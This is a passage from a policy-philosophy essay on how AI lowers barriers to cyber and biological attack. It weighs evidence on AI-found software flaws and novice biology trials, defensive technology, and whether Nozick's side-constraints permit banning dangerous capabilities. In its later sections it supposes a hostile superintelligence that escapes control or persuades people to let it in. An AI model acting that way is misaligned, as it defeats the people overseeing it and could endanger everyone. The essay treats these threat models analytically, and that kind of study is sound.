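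*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attacks on both of the institute's simulated networks. On one of them, it succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. However, Quinn reports that AISI could not determine whether the model could break into well-defended systems.

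There is less evidence from real attacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an intrusion in which the attacker automated 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepped in only at critical decisions. As of February 2026, they knew of no real attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish. Google has since identified an attacker who had used AI, it believes, to help develop an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the flaw.

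A head start like Glasswing's helps only until other models catch up. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by six to seven months, they would have matched Mythos Preview around October or November 2026, or somewhat later because it was so far ahead of the trend.

### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the results. On November 2, 2026, it stood as follows:

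| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be fixed | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only one in six of the candidates, but they confirmed 94 percent of those, so most of the candidates are probably real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without this review. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

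The security firm VulnCheck, a critic of the program, made its own count five months after the launch. It found 202 flaws fixed and another 2,096 reported without a confirmed fix, so about one in eleven had a confirmed fix. Neither count is exact. The number of fixes is too low because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many reported findings were duplicates.

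There are too few people to fix the flaws. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that presumably excludes flaws nobody patched. Companies fixing their own code were much faster. Customers of a tool built on a weaker, publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

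The reports are a first step toward safer software. But an attacker with a comparable model would probably find many of the same flaws, and roughly 4,500 of the reported flaws had no known fix.

### Twice as many recorded flaws

The number of publicly recorded software flaws, each of which gets an identifier called a CVE, has roughly doubled. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites 97,664 for 2026 by November 14, against 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by November 13, and one of its researchers attributes most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI. Only 442 of the year's CVEs, about half a percent, came from Anthropic.

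Some of the growth has other causes. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions organizations clearing their backlogs, more advisories on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the growing amount of software. The increase in recorded flaws also doesn't mean that software has become worse, because most of these flaws existed before anyone looked for them.

Attackers have not kept pace with the discoveries. According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws known to be exploited has stayed near 1.4 percent in 2026. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws out of more than 40,000 in 2025. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck (2026) traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited a similar share of them, 14 flaws or 1.3 percent.

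If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays at 1.4 percent while the number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. Other counts show slower growth. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that a US government catalog of exploited flaws grew 37 percent faster than a year earlier, while published flaws rose 105 percent. *Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) gives figures from Google's threat researchers, and *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) gives Microsoft's. The Next Web reports how many flaws attackers exploited soon after publication.

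| What the source counted | Earlier | Later | Bears on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published per month | 5,045 in January 2026 | 10,740 in August 2026 | Both | Greig |
| Flaws Microsoft fixed per month | About 100 before June 2026 | 1,415 in October 2026 | Mostly defense | Dontje |
| Flaws published and exploited in the same period | 127 in all of 2025 | 141 from January to August 2026 | Attack | Greig |
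| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 in 2025 | About 200 in 2026 | Attack | The Next Web |

Google's count averages about 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up two thirds from 11 in 2025. Exploitation is growing, though more slowly than discovery on most of these measures. When Microsoft released its October fixes, attackers were known to have used one of the 1,415 flaws. These counts include only detected attacks, and attackers have had little time to exploit flaws published late in the year.

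In July a VulnCheck researcher told Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, that AI was so far helping people research flaws more than exploit them. But Google's data from September show attackers concentrating on flaws that the software's developers had already fixed. Attackers can locate such a flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software, and AI can speed up the comparison. Early in 2026, for example, an AI agent found a serious flaw in a BeyondTrust product. Within four days of the flaw's publication, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and by the end of the week five more groups were doing so.

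Defenders who find and fix a flaw can therefore put anyone slow to install the fix at greater risk. The Microsoft figures are good news for organizations that update their computers within a day or two, but the October release in effect gave attackers a list of more than a thousand flaws to exploit at organizations that take longer.

Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security unit, expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code, which would fit the curl result. Whether the surge levels off everywhere depends on how many flaws new code contains, and AI now writes a lot of it.

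### Small and slow organizations

In 2025, before any of these figures existed, Murphy and Stone argued that averages would hide which organizations become less secure. They distinguish leading-edge organizations, such as Google, which can search all their own software and fix it quickly, from trailing-edge ones with old software and few security staff. AI could make the first group safer than ever while leaving the second much worse off.

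Their reason is that cheaper attacks make more targets worthwhile. Suppose breaking into a company takes $20,000 of skilled work and brings in $5,000 on average, so nobody bothers. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000, the same company becomes a profitable target without having changed anything. In the British survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 40 percent of businesses used two-factor authentication and 19 percent had trained staff in security within the past year. Companies without such protections tend to spend more on security only after an attack.

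The 2026 data partly support this. Fast attacks on flaws that already have a fix harm the organizations that are slow to install it. But the data don't yet show the flood of attacks on small targets that Murphy and Stone expected. Counts of exploited flaws could not show it directly, because a flaw used against ten thousand companies counts once.

This matters more than the average in a framework of 200 communities. If they behaved like the businesses in the same survey, about 136 of them would have no policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In the BeyondTrust case, six groups were attacking within a week.

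AI may also weaken the threat of punishment. Murphy and Stone point out that investigators have often identified attackers from their habits, such as how they write exploits or reuse old code. An attack that AI writes from scratch may contain fewer such clues, which would lower the chance of being caught just as attacking becomes easier.

Bengio and colleagues leave open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in software, but they mention one disadvantage for defenders. A hospital or power company needs assurance that an AI tool is reliable before it can use the tool on critical systems, and no standard way of providing that assurance exists. Attackers can use any tool that works without waiting for such assurance.

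### Trials in biology

Nobody can count flaws and fixes in biology, and researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. Even studying the question may break national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore measure how well people do on harmless tasks that require similar skills, and nearly all of this evidence concerns attack rather than defense.

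OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, according to a study cited by Bengio and colleagues. Novices can also use AI models' knowledge, at least for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to large language models (LLMs) reached over 17 percent accuracy, compared with about 5 percent for novices who had only the internet. On a virology test, the average score was 28 percent with LLMs and 5 percent without. Novices with LLMs often scored close to or above human experts.

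The largest test so far of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial with 153 participants. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The experimenters gave them goals but no instructions and did not let them contact anyone for help. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

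AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. Four people (5.2 percent) completed them with AI, and five (6.6 percent) did so without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, a range that includes no effect.

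The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. With only nine successes in total, the result is roughly compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or nearly tripled it. The models were also well over a year old by December 2026.

Other results are mixed. In an Anthropic study, a model without safeguards gave substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on tasks meant to stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies mostly found small effects or none, but Bengio and colleagues consider those studies outdated and note that the samples were small and possibly unrepresentative.

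Both 2026 trials enrolled novices, so they don't show what AI does for trained biologists. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or lets novices do things they couldn't before. Helping novices would increase N, the number of communities able to cause a catastrophe, while helping experts would make the communities already in that group more dangerous.

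Specialized AI tools for designing proteins and other biological parts are mostly for experts, though chat interfaces are making them easier to use. One survey that Bengio and colleagues cite rated 23 percent of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and more than 60 percent of those were fully open source. Another found that only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards. These tools can also aid defense, because researchers use them to design treatments.

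### What the developers concluded

AI companies publish their own risk assessments when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card. Bengio and colleagues summarize the conclusions of three companies in 2025:

- OpenAI treated GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" in biology and turned on extra safeguards. It called this precautionary, because it had no definitive evidence that the models could help a novice cause severe harm.
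- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier model. Its tests had not shown that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could not rule out that further tests would.
- Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for chemical and biological risk, and added protections.

The three companies could no longer rule out that their models could help a novice build a weapon, as they had been able to do for earlier models. None announced that its model could give such help. Their safeguards make attack harder only for people who use the companies' own services.

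### Why fixes spread faster in software

A programmer writes a software fix once, and a billion devices can download it within days at almost no cost. Developers can test it on copies of the program and send out another if it causes trouble. A vaccine has to go through human trials, and then factories have to make a dose for each person and someone has to deliver it. The first COVID-19 vaccines, the fastest ever developed, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to their first authorization. Changing the ventilation of buildings takes even longer.

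Software defenders can also search their own code before an attack and remove the flaws they find, which nobody can do with the human body. A community with good backups can restore its computers after even the worst cyberattack, but deaths from a biological attack can't be reversed.

Murphy and Stone point out that an attacker can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, whereas making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory. A model that can write and run code can therefore do nearly all of a software attacker's work. In biology, a model can supply knowledge, but a person still has to get the materials and do the work by hand. AI has lowered the barriers to attack faster in software, where defenders can also respond faster. Attackers have gained less in biology so far, but defenders would need much longer to respond if that changed.

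The contrast has exceptions. Plenty of software runs on machines that nobody updates, such as old medical equipment. In Google's data, 14 percent of the exploited flaws were in devices placed at the edge of a network to protect it. A cyberattack on water or power systems could also kill people who had installed every patch on their own computers.

### Two readings of the evidence

These studies are evidence about which barriers to attack are falling and how fast. None of them shows that a cheap means of ending civilization exists today. They measure break-ins, bug reports, test scores and harmless laboratory exercises, and a catastrophe would require much more than any of these.

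A pessimist can argue that the knowledge barrier in biology has largely gone and that the other barriers are weakening. The laboratory trial used old models, and small gains can multiply. If AI makes each of a project's five steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project becomes 5.4 times as likely to succeed. Bengio and colleagues also report that AI agents can now operate laboratory equipment, which reduces the need for skilled hands. And a trial with 153 ordinary volunteers cannot show how much AI helps the most able and determined person in a million, who is the main worry. The software figures also show how society reacts to a sudden increase in capability. Society had a warning, money and a head start of some months, but most of the flaws reported to open-source projects were still open half a year later.

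The multiplication is unreliable because the estimate of 1.4 is so uncertain that the same five steps could give anything from a fifth of the original chance to more than a hundred times as much. The trial showed no such compounding, since about as many people completed the core tasks without AI as with it.

Optimists can point out that forecasts of disaster have so far predicted more harm than has occurred. Recorded software flaws doubled, but the number exploited within a month of publication hardly changed. GPT-5.5 scored close to an early version of Mythos Preview on hacking tests, and its general release led to no catastrophe. Browsers and other well-funded software are becoming measurably harder to attack. In biology, models that did better than most experts on a written test made little difference in the laboratory. This suggests that practical skill is a stronger barrier than many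 people feared, and defenders can prepare while it holds.

The optimists have the stronger argument in software, at least for communities that can install fixes quickly. Most attackers of software want money or secrets, and people survive even a bad year of attacks and can learn from it. In biology, the optimists' case depends on one barrier, practical skill, which researchers have tested properly only with models from mid-2025. We would learn more about the danger to a framework by repeating the eight-week trial with current models and adding a group of trained biologists than by counting software flaws for another year.

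## Defenses that let an order survive an attack

Making attacks survivable restricts a framework's pluralism less than any other remedy. If an engineered virus can't spread far and a break-in can't reach the power grid, communities have much less reason to watch a suspicious neighbor or tell it what it may build. Good defenses work even when no one knows who might attack or why, so they protect against accidents and the few actors who want catastrophe for its own sake, as well as against ordinary aggressors.

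### Building the defense first

In 2002 Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from nature or from other technologies. He argues that this makes sense even if everything that can be invented eventually will be, because the order of invention still matters. Ideally, protection arrives before the dangerous technology. If it can't, a shorter gap between the two leaves less time for something to go wrong. If 200 communities are capable of causing a catastrophe and each has a 0.1 percent chance of doing so per year, cutting the gap from five years to two lowers the risk of a catastrophe during the gap from 63 to 33 percent.

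He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because it could let a bomb program fit into a smaller plant, and slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not make up for that. He would speed up technologies for monitoring disease outbreaks.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has a more political version called defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. He introduced it in the essay *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), where he argues that the direction of technology matters and that the pursuit of profit will not by itself lead to the right one. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) favors technologies that shift the balance toward defense without handing more power to a central authority.

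Buterin thinks decentralized and liberal orders do best when defense is easy. When it is hard, he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. Spreading technology without favoring defense therefore risks either a catastrophe or a protector who never gives up power. Centralized defense is also risky because the center can be the source of the danger. Buterin mentions the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that Covid was airborne, and the possibility that government-funded research caused the pandemic. He also argues that slowing all technology down rewards whoever cheats.

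*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) restates the second criterion as a preference for technology that a small group can deploy. An engineered virus would also meet that criterion, so a technology has to meet both.

Buterin most recently applied these views to AI companies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). The writer Scott Alexander had defended a plan in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause when AI is about to become dangerous, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful companies catch up. Buterin objects that people on both sides of a conflict usually have good reason to think they are right, and he prefers methods that would make the world better if everyone used them. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also warns that several companies following the plan might see one another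 as threats, which is the security dilemma again. He would rather spread defensive AI tools so widely that nobody has a decisive advantage, and he suggests splitting a model's weights between jurisdictions.

He also sympathizes with companies that publish their models' weights, which is hard to reconcile with his first criterion. A published model helps defenders, but it can also suddenly make many small communities capable of attack, whereas an air filter is much harder to use against anyone.

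### Clean air, masks and early warning

Clean air works even against an unidentified virus, because it reduces the dose people breathe in. In the standard model of airborne infection, a person's chance of catching a disease in a room is 1 − e^(−dose), and doubling the supply of clean air halves the dose. Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light all add to that supply. An N95 mask filters out at least 95 percent of test particles, though a badly fitting one leaks around the edges.

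| Chance of infection with no protection | With four times as much clean air | With a well-fitting N95 mask as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 53% | 3.7% |

Cleaner air protects people most when they would otherwise breathe in a small dose of a virus, as in an ordinary office. If someone releases the virus directly into a crowded hall, most people there might need to be wearing masks already.

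An epidemic dies out once each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so a defense can stop it without protecting everyone. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 of a disease that might once have been five times worse than Covid. In his scenario, buildings already filter their air, and pocket devices detect the virus in a single breath. When the devices sound an alarm, 60 percent of people put on masks, or stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak is over within two months. If those people neither caught nor spread the virus, the outbreak would die out as long as the filters had already brought transmission below 2.5 infections per case.

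The story is fiction, but its arithmetic is right, and 40 percent of the people in it do nothing. If people from different communities mixed evenly, 80 of 200 equally large communities could ignore the advice and the epidemic would still end. But a single holdout can cause a ban on engineering such viruses to fail. Defenses are therefore much easier to combine with pluralism than bans, although people who refuse protection and live together could still have a severe outbreak among themselves.

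Early detection gives defenders more time to respond. If cases double every four days, a system that notices an outbreak at 10 cases instead of 1,000 gives almost four weeks' extra warning. That is enough time to hand out masks, but far too little to develop and distribute a vaccine. Wastewater monitoring can provide early warning because infected people often shed a virus before they see a doctor, or without ever seeing one. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats the Covid pandemic as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring. As its title suggests, resilience can also deter attacks, because an attacker who expects to achieve little has less reason to try.

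Defenses that work against natural diseases may fail against designed ones. Smith and Naam (2026) point out in *AI biosecurity* that people could use AI to design germs to kill, whereas natural germs kill by accident. An attacker could choose a virus that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill, so a system that counts sick patients would detect it too late. Testing wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material might still find it. Filters would work as well as before, unless the attacker chose a germ that spreads through food or insects.

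### Software that contains a break-in

Developers can rule out a whole class of software flaws in advance instead of searching for flaws one at a time, which works poorly when developers keep adding new ones. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each attributed about 70 percent of their serious security flaws to mistakes in handling memory. Programming languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically.

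Mathematical proof can give stronger assurance that software is correct. The core of an operating system called seL4 has a computer-checked proof that its code does what its specification says. The first version of that proof took roughly 20 person-years and covered fewer than 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, a proof for ten million lines would take about 20,000 person-years, so until AI makes proofs much less work, it makes sense to prove only the parts on which everything else depends.

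seL4 also isolates the components that run on top of it. A component can use a region of memory or contact another component only if it has explicit permission, and designers give each one only the permissions it needs. An attacker who takes over a drone's camera software therefore doesn't gain control of its engines. Systems built this way withstood a hacking challenge organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The proof has limits, though, because it assumes that the hardware works as described, and it is no help against an attacker who tricks an administrator into granting access.

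The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on secure AI, takes seL4 as a model for a world with many AI powers. It prefers many AIs, people and institutions with limited powers, so that the whole survives the failure of any part. A single superintelligence under one global authority would keep the peace through surveillance, and nobody could correct it if it failed or fell into the wrong hands. The institute wants the US National Security Agency to tell companies about the flaws it has collected in their products, and developers to open their models to public testing earlier. It also favors specialized AI tools for scientists over general-purpose agents, and personal AIs that negotiate agreements for their owners. These personal AIs might be able to read one another's code and check in advance that the other side will honor an agreement, which could make agreements among 200 communities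 much easier to reach.

The institute says people haven't sufficiently explored whether many powers are safer than one, and it doesn't claim to have shown that they are. Suppose each of five leading AIs independently has an 80 percent chance of being safe. The chance that at least one is safe is then 99.97 percent, and the chance that at least one is unsafe is 67 percent. Five AIs are much safer than one if defenses let the safe ones contain an unsafe one, but a single AI with a 20 percent risk is safer if any unsafe AI can destroy everyone. Five AIs trained in similar ways might also all fail together.

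### The price of fire safety

Nielsen compares protection against engineered diseases to fire safety. Societies have changed almost everything around the match, with fire-resistant materials, building codes, alarms and fire departments, but nobody tries to make matches that can't start a dangerous fire. He puts American spending on fire safety at more than $300 billion in 2014, or over $900 per person. The study he cites estimated the total cost of fire, so the figure may include damage as well as protection. Even so, it shows that a rich society will pay a great deal, year after year, for protection against a familiar danger. The Foresight Institute's grants for secure AI and related brain research come to $3–5 million a year, about what fire cost the United States every ten minutes in 2014.

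Nielsen also points out that laboratory space at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, costs within a small multiple of San Francisco real estate, an observation he believes Carl Shulman made first. Both cost very roughly $1,000 per square foot. He thinks society could afford to secure all its buildings if biological disasters became common or severe enough, though he doesn't propose making them all laboratories.

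This seems too optimistic for most of the world. At 100 square feet per person, space for a community of 5,000 would cost $500 million, and space for the whole world would cost about $800 trillion, which is several years of global output. These laboratories are also designed mainly to keep germs in, while a refuge has to keep them out. Better filters in ordinary buildings would cost far less, and they only have to slow a virus enough for the epidemic to shrink.

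The comparison with fire is also weaker in one respect, because an attacker can seek out the one building without sprinklers. Fire safety relies partly on compulsory building codes, which, as Nielsen says, many people dislike. A framework could let each community decide what its own buildings need, and let other communities require masks or tests for visitors from that community.

### Who would pay

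Markets provide some kinds of safety very well. Nielsen writes that airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in 50 years because a crash immediately costs the airline and the manufacturer a lot of money. Markets do much worse when the harm appears late or falls on other people.

The same problem arises between communities. Suppose a station that detects outbreaks costs $5 million a year and saves each of 200 communities an expected $50,000. The total benefit is $10 million, twice the cost, but no community would build the station on its own. Defenses with a large private benefit are easier to pay for, such as clean air, which also prevents colds, and good backups, which also protect against ordinary criminals.

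Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that Bostrom and Buterin both leave open how to make protective technology profitable. He suggests looking at a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax. Buterin has since proposed that if an AI hacks equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm, the equipment's owner should be liable. This would give everyone who owns a datacenter or a laboratory a reason to secure it. Liability also suits a rule-based pluralist order better than a tax would, because it resembles compensation for harm. But nobody could collect after the worst catastrophes, so liability would have to work mainly through smaller incidents and the insurance premiums that follow them.

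Private investors have begun to fund defense on a small scale. 80,000 Hours advertised a program for startups working on defensive technology. The program covers founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in their company. That may be enough for a product people want to buy, but an outbreak station in a poor region has no customers to attract investors.

Poor communities might stay exposed for this reason. Suppose 40 of 200 equally large communities can afford nothing, and protecting them costs as much per person as Americans spend on fire. Each member of the other 160 would have to pay about $235 a year. Paying would be in their own interest, because a virus that circulates freely in 40 communities will keep reaching the rest, and attackers can use hijacked computers anywhere. But each of the 160 communities would prefer that the others pay, and on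 one reading of Nozick, the framework's authority is not allowed to tax them. Defense therefore probably requires a common fund, though it may not require a ruler.

### Threats that no defense stops

Bostrom considers a vulnerability closed when people can prevent the destructive technology from doing unacceptable damage at a reasonable cost. That may never become possible for some technologies, and he suggests that nuclear weapons may be an example. If destruction still has the advantage at technological maturity, when there is little left to invent, differential development can only delay the problem. The world stays vulnerable permanently unless it changes how it polices and governs itself.

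It is hard to know in advance which threats are like this. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a technology's danger usually depends on its surroundings. A germ may devastate one population but hardly affect another that is already immune. But he thinks there may also be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely difficult to defend against whatever else people have built. A cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be one, though he considers it implausible. He is more worried about tiny machines that copy themselves.

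His earlier notes describe a planet where this would be true of fire. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there until somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark. The magnesium then burns hot enough to extract more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire destroys everything in its path. Nobody would have thought to write a building code before the first fire, and a code would not have helped.

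A hostile superintelligence may be another threat without a passive defense. Filters and isolated software would block some easy routes, but it could look for one the defenders had overlooked or persuade people to let it in. Buterin takes seriously the objection that good defenses might take decades to build while superintelligence might be only a few years away. If liability rules were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies signed a weekly renewal, which would have to cover either all of the chips or none.

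He argues that a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. The plan is a sensible backup, but it departs from his second criterion because any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign.

### Does distance help?

A community can also try to isolate itself. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa kept out ships that might carry the disease, and nobody there died of it. Neighboring Western Samoa let in an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its people. Isolation can work if the community closes its borders in time and can live without trade for as long as necessary.

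A few well-stocked shelters might prevent human extinction, but they wouldn't save a pluralist order. If they protected 10,000 people and everyone else died, hardly any of the communities that made up the order would be left.

Shelters can also alarm neighboring communities. A community that could wait out an epidemic in shelters has less to fear from starting one, as does a community with a secret vaccine. Defenses that everyone shares, such as published vaccine designs, don't create this suspicion.

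Space settlements would be harder to reach than any island. The journey to Mars takes six to nine months, long enough for symptoms of most infections to appear on the way. The distance would not protect a settlement there from a cyberattack, because a radio signal reaches Mars within about 20 minutes. The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, so a weapon sent from there at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to arrive, and its target could see the launch about 38 years before impact. If ten settlements around different stars each had an independent 10 percent chance of destroying themselves within a century, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion.

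That calculation assumes every disaster stays local. Some people argued in 2025 that settling other star systems would make humanity less safe, because each new system adds people who could cause a disaster that spreads to all the others. They might release self-replicating weapons or trigger vacuum decay, a speculative collapse of the laws of physics that would expand at nearly the speed of light. If each system had a 0.1 percent chance per century of starting such a disaster, the risk to everyone would be about 1 percent per century with 10 systems and 63 percent with 1,000. Policing distant systems would be nearly impossible, since an inspector would take decades to arrive.

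Distance between settled star systems helps against disasters that stay local but increases the danger from those that spread. Nobody knows whether a weapon that could destroy every settled system is possible. Settling other stars would come too late to protect anyone from the first communities able to build an engineered virus or a superintelligence, because those communities will all be on Earth.

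## Whether side-constraints permit a ban on dangerous capability

If no defense can stop a weapon or a superintelligence, communities can protect themselves only by preventing others from building it. But a framework forbids only harm, and a community that is still building has harmed nobody. Nozick faced a smaller version of this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined a few people who refuse to join the association that protects everyone else, and who punish wrongdoers themselves. They might kill an innocent person by mistake, so the association can't always wait to see what they do. Nozick thought some probability short of certainty must justify stopping them in advance. He never found a rule for how high it must be, but his arguments about risk still help decide what a framework may forbid.

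### Between banning every risk and allowing them all

Nozick uses "forbidding" an act to mean punishing people for it as well as making them compensate their victims. Forbidding every act that might harm someone without their consent would go too far. It would rule out mines and trains, which put strangers at risk, because a railway could never get the consent of everyone a train might hit. Under such a ban, people could also be punished for accidents.

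A rule that allows every risky act as long as the person pays for any damage also fails. Some injuries are beyond compensation, and some people could never pay for the harm they cause. It is also unfair to let someone take a thing and pay its owner just enough to leave them no worse off, because the taker keeps all the gains from a deal the owner never got to negotiate.

Nozick argues that there is a public interest in forbidding acts that people fear even when they expect full compensation. Someone who hears that a neighbor broke an arm and collected $2,000 in damages may think the neighbor was lucky. But if a man tells you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will probably spend the month afraid. Paying his victims does nothing for the people he frightened but never attacked.

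However, fear is a poor guide to which laboratories to close, because people may all fear a harmless project and be unaware of a dangerous one kept secret. Nozick did not rely on fear alone. He thinks others may stop someone who decides whom to punish by reading tea leaves, because the method is so unreliable, even if the person does this only once every ten years and so causes no general fear.

Nozick also considers making people pay everyone they put at risk, whether or not any harm follows. This would suit a catastrophe that leaves nobody to compensate afterwards. Suppose people would accept $5 for each one-in-a-million chance of death. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would owe eight billion people $5 each, or $40 billion. If the chance were 1 percent, it would owe each person $50,000, or $400 trillion in all, which is several years of global output. The cost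 alone would stop the most dangerous projects. But some people would refuse the risk at any price, and someone who would take $5 for a small personal risk may want far more if their children and their whole community would die with them. Nozick himself worries about the expense of calculating and making so many payments.

A cheaper scheme, which he takes from the legal scholar Charles Fried, lets people impose ordinary risks on one another without payment. Drivers, for example, accept risk from each other in exchange for being allowed to drive. The scheme works only when both sides benefit. A farming community that doesn't want advanced AI gains nothing from a right to build it, so it has no reason to accept the risk from communities that build it.

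### Does the harm depend on another wrong decision?

Nozick's discussion of preemptive attack gives a more definite test. According to the usual doctrine, country X may strike first if country Y is about to attack, or has announced that it will attack once it is ready, but not merely because Y is getting stronger and might attack someday.

Nozick rejects the explanation that the cases differ because an attack is more likely in the first. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that Y, as it grows stronger, will attack X within ten years. X may not strike first. Now suppose Y has started the countdown on a new device that has a 5 percent chance of conquering X and otherwise does nothing. X may strike to stop it, even though the odds are the same.

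Nozick suggests that the cases differ because Y has already done everything necessary with the device, whereas a Y that is only getting stronger still has to decide to attack. On this view, others may not forbid an act that would do harm only if the agent later made another major decision to do wrong, unless the act is a planned step toward that wrong. He offers this tentatively, in stronger and weaker versions, and leaves the underlying theory for another time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never developed the book's views further or responded to its many critics.

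The test gives different answers for three kinds of dangerous project.

**Storing a weapon.** An engineered virus in a guarded freezer harms nobody unless someone decides to release it. If its owners want it only to deter attacks, the test protects them as long as the virus stays in the freezer. If it has a 1 percent chance of leaking each year, it could cause harm without any further decision, so others may treat it like the device. The same is true of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensors detect an attack, since a faulty sensor could set it off.

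When someone publishes a recipe for a dangerous capability, the further decision to do wrong belongs to the readers. Nozick says the first version of his principle would protect publishing the plans of banks' alarm systems. A later version protects acts that make the agent's own future wrongdoing more likely, but is less clear about acts that help others do wrong. He also denies that blaming one person leaves less blame for another, so a community that publishes a recipe hoping someone will use it can't escape responsibility by blaming the reader. Publishing for scientific reasons is harder to judge. But once the recipe reaches the apocalyptic residual, nobody can take it back, which leaves the victims in nearly the same position as if a device's countdown had started.

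**Training an AI that may escape control.** Of the three bans, this is the easiest to justify, because harm can follow without anyone deciding to do wrong. The builders may still have choices to make, such as whether to connect the AI to the internet, but they would make them believing it was safe. If neighbors waited for someone to decide to do wrong before they intervened, they would be too late. The builders could object that the AI itself makes the wrong decision. But if the AI is a mechanism, they set it in motion, and if it is an agent, they are still responsible for their own part even if it is also to blame.

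The third answer covers only the risk of losing control. If the builders could reliably control a superintelligence, it would be like the stored weapon, harmful only if they chose to misuse it. Under Nozick's test, neighbors who fear an accident therefore have a stronger case than neighbors who fear conquest, even if both would lose everything.

Nozick anticipated the main objection, that by the time Y decides to attack, X may be too weak to defend itself. He replied that it is not absurd to make X wait, provided that Y has good reasons for its early steps and they do not commit it to any later wrong. This is reasonable if waiting means X will have a harder war to fight, but if Y's weapon could kill everyone in X within days, waiting means giving up self-defense. The test would work better with an exception for capabilities that leave others no chance to respond. For these, the decision that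 matters would be the last one that others can still respond to, which may be the decision to build.

### Weapons that cannot spare the innocent

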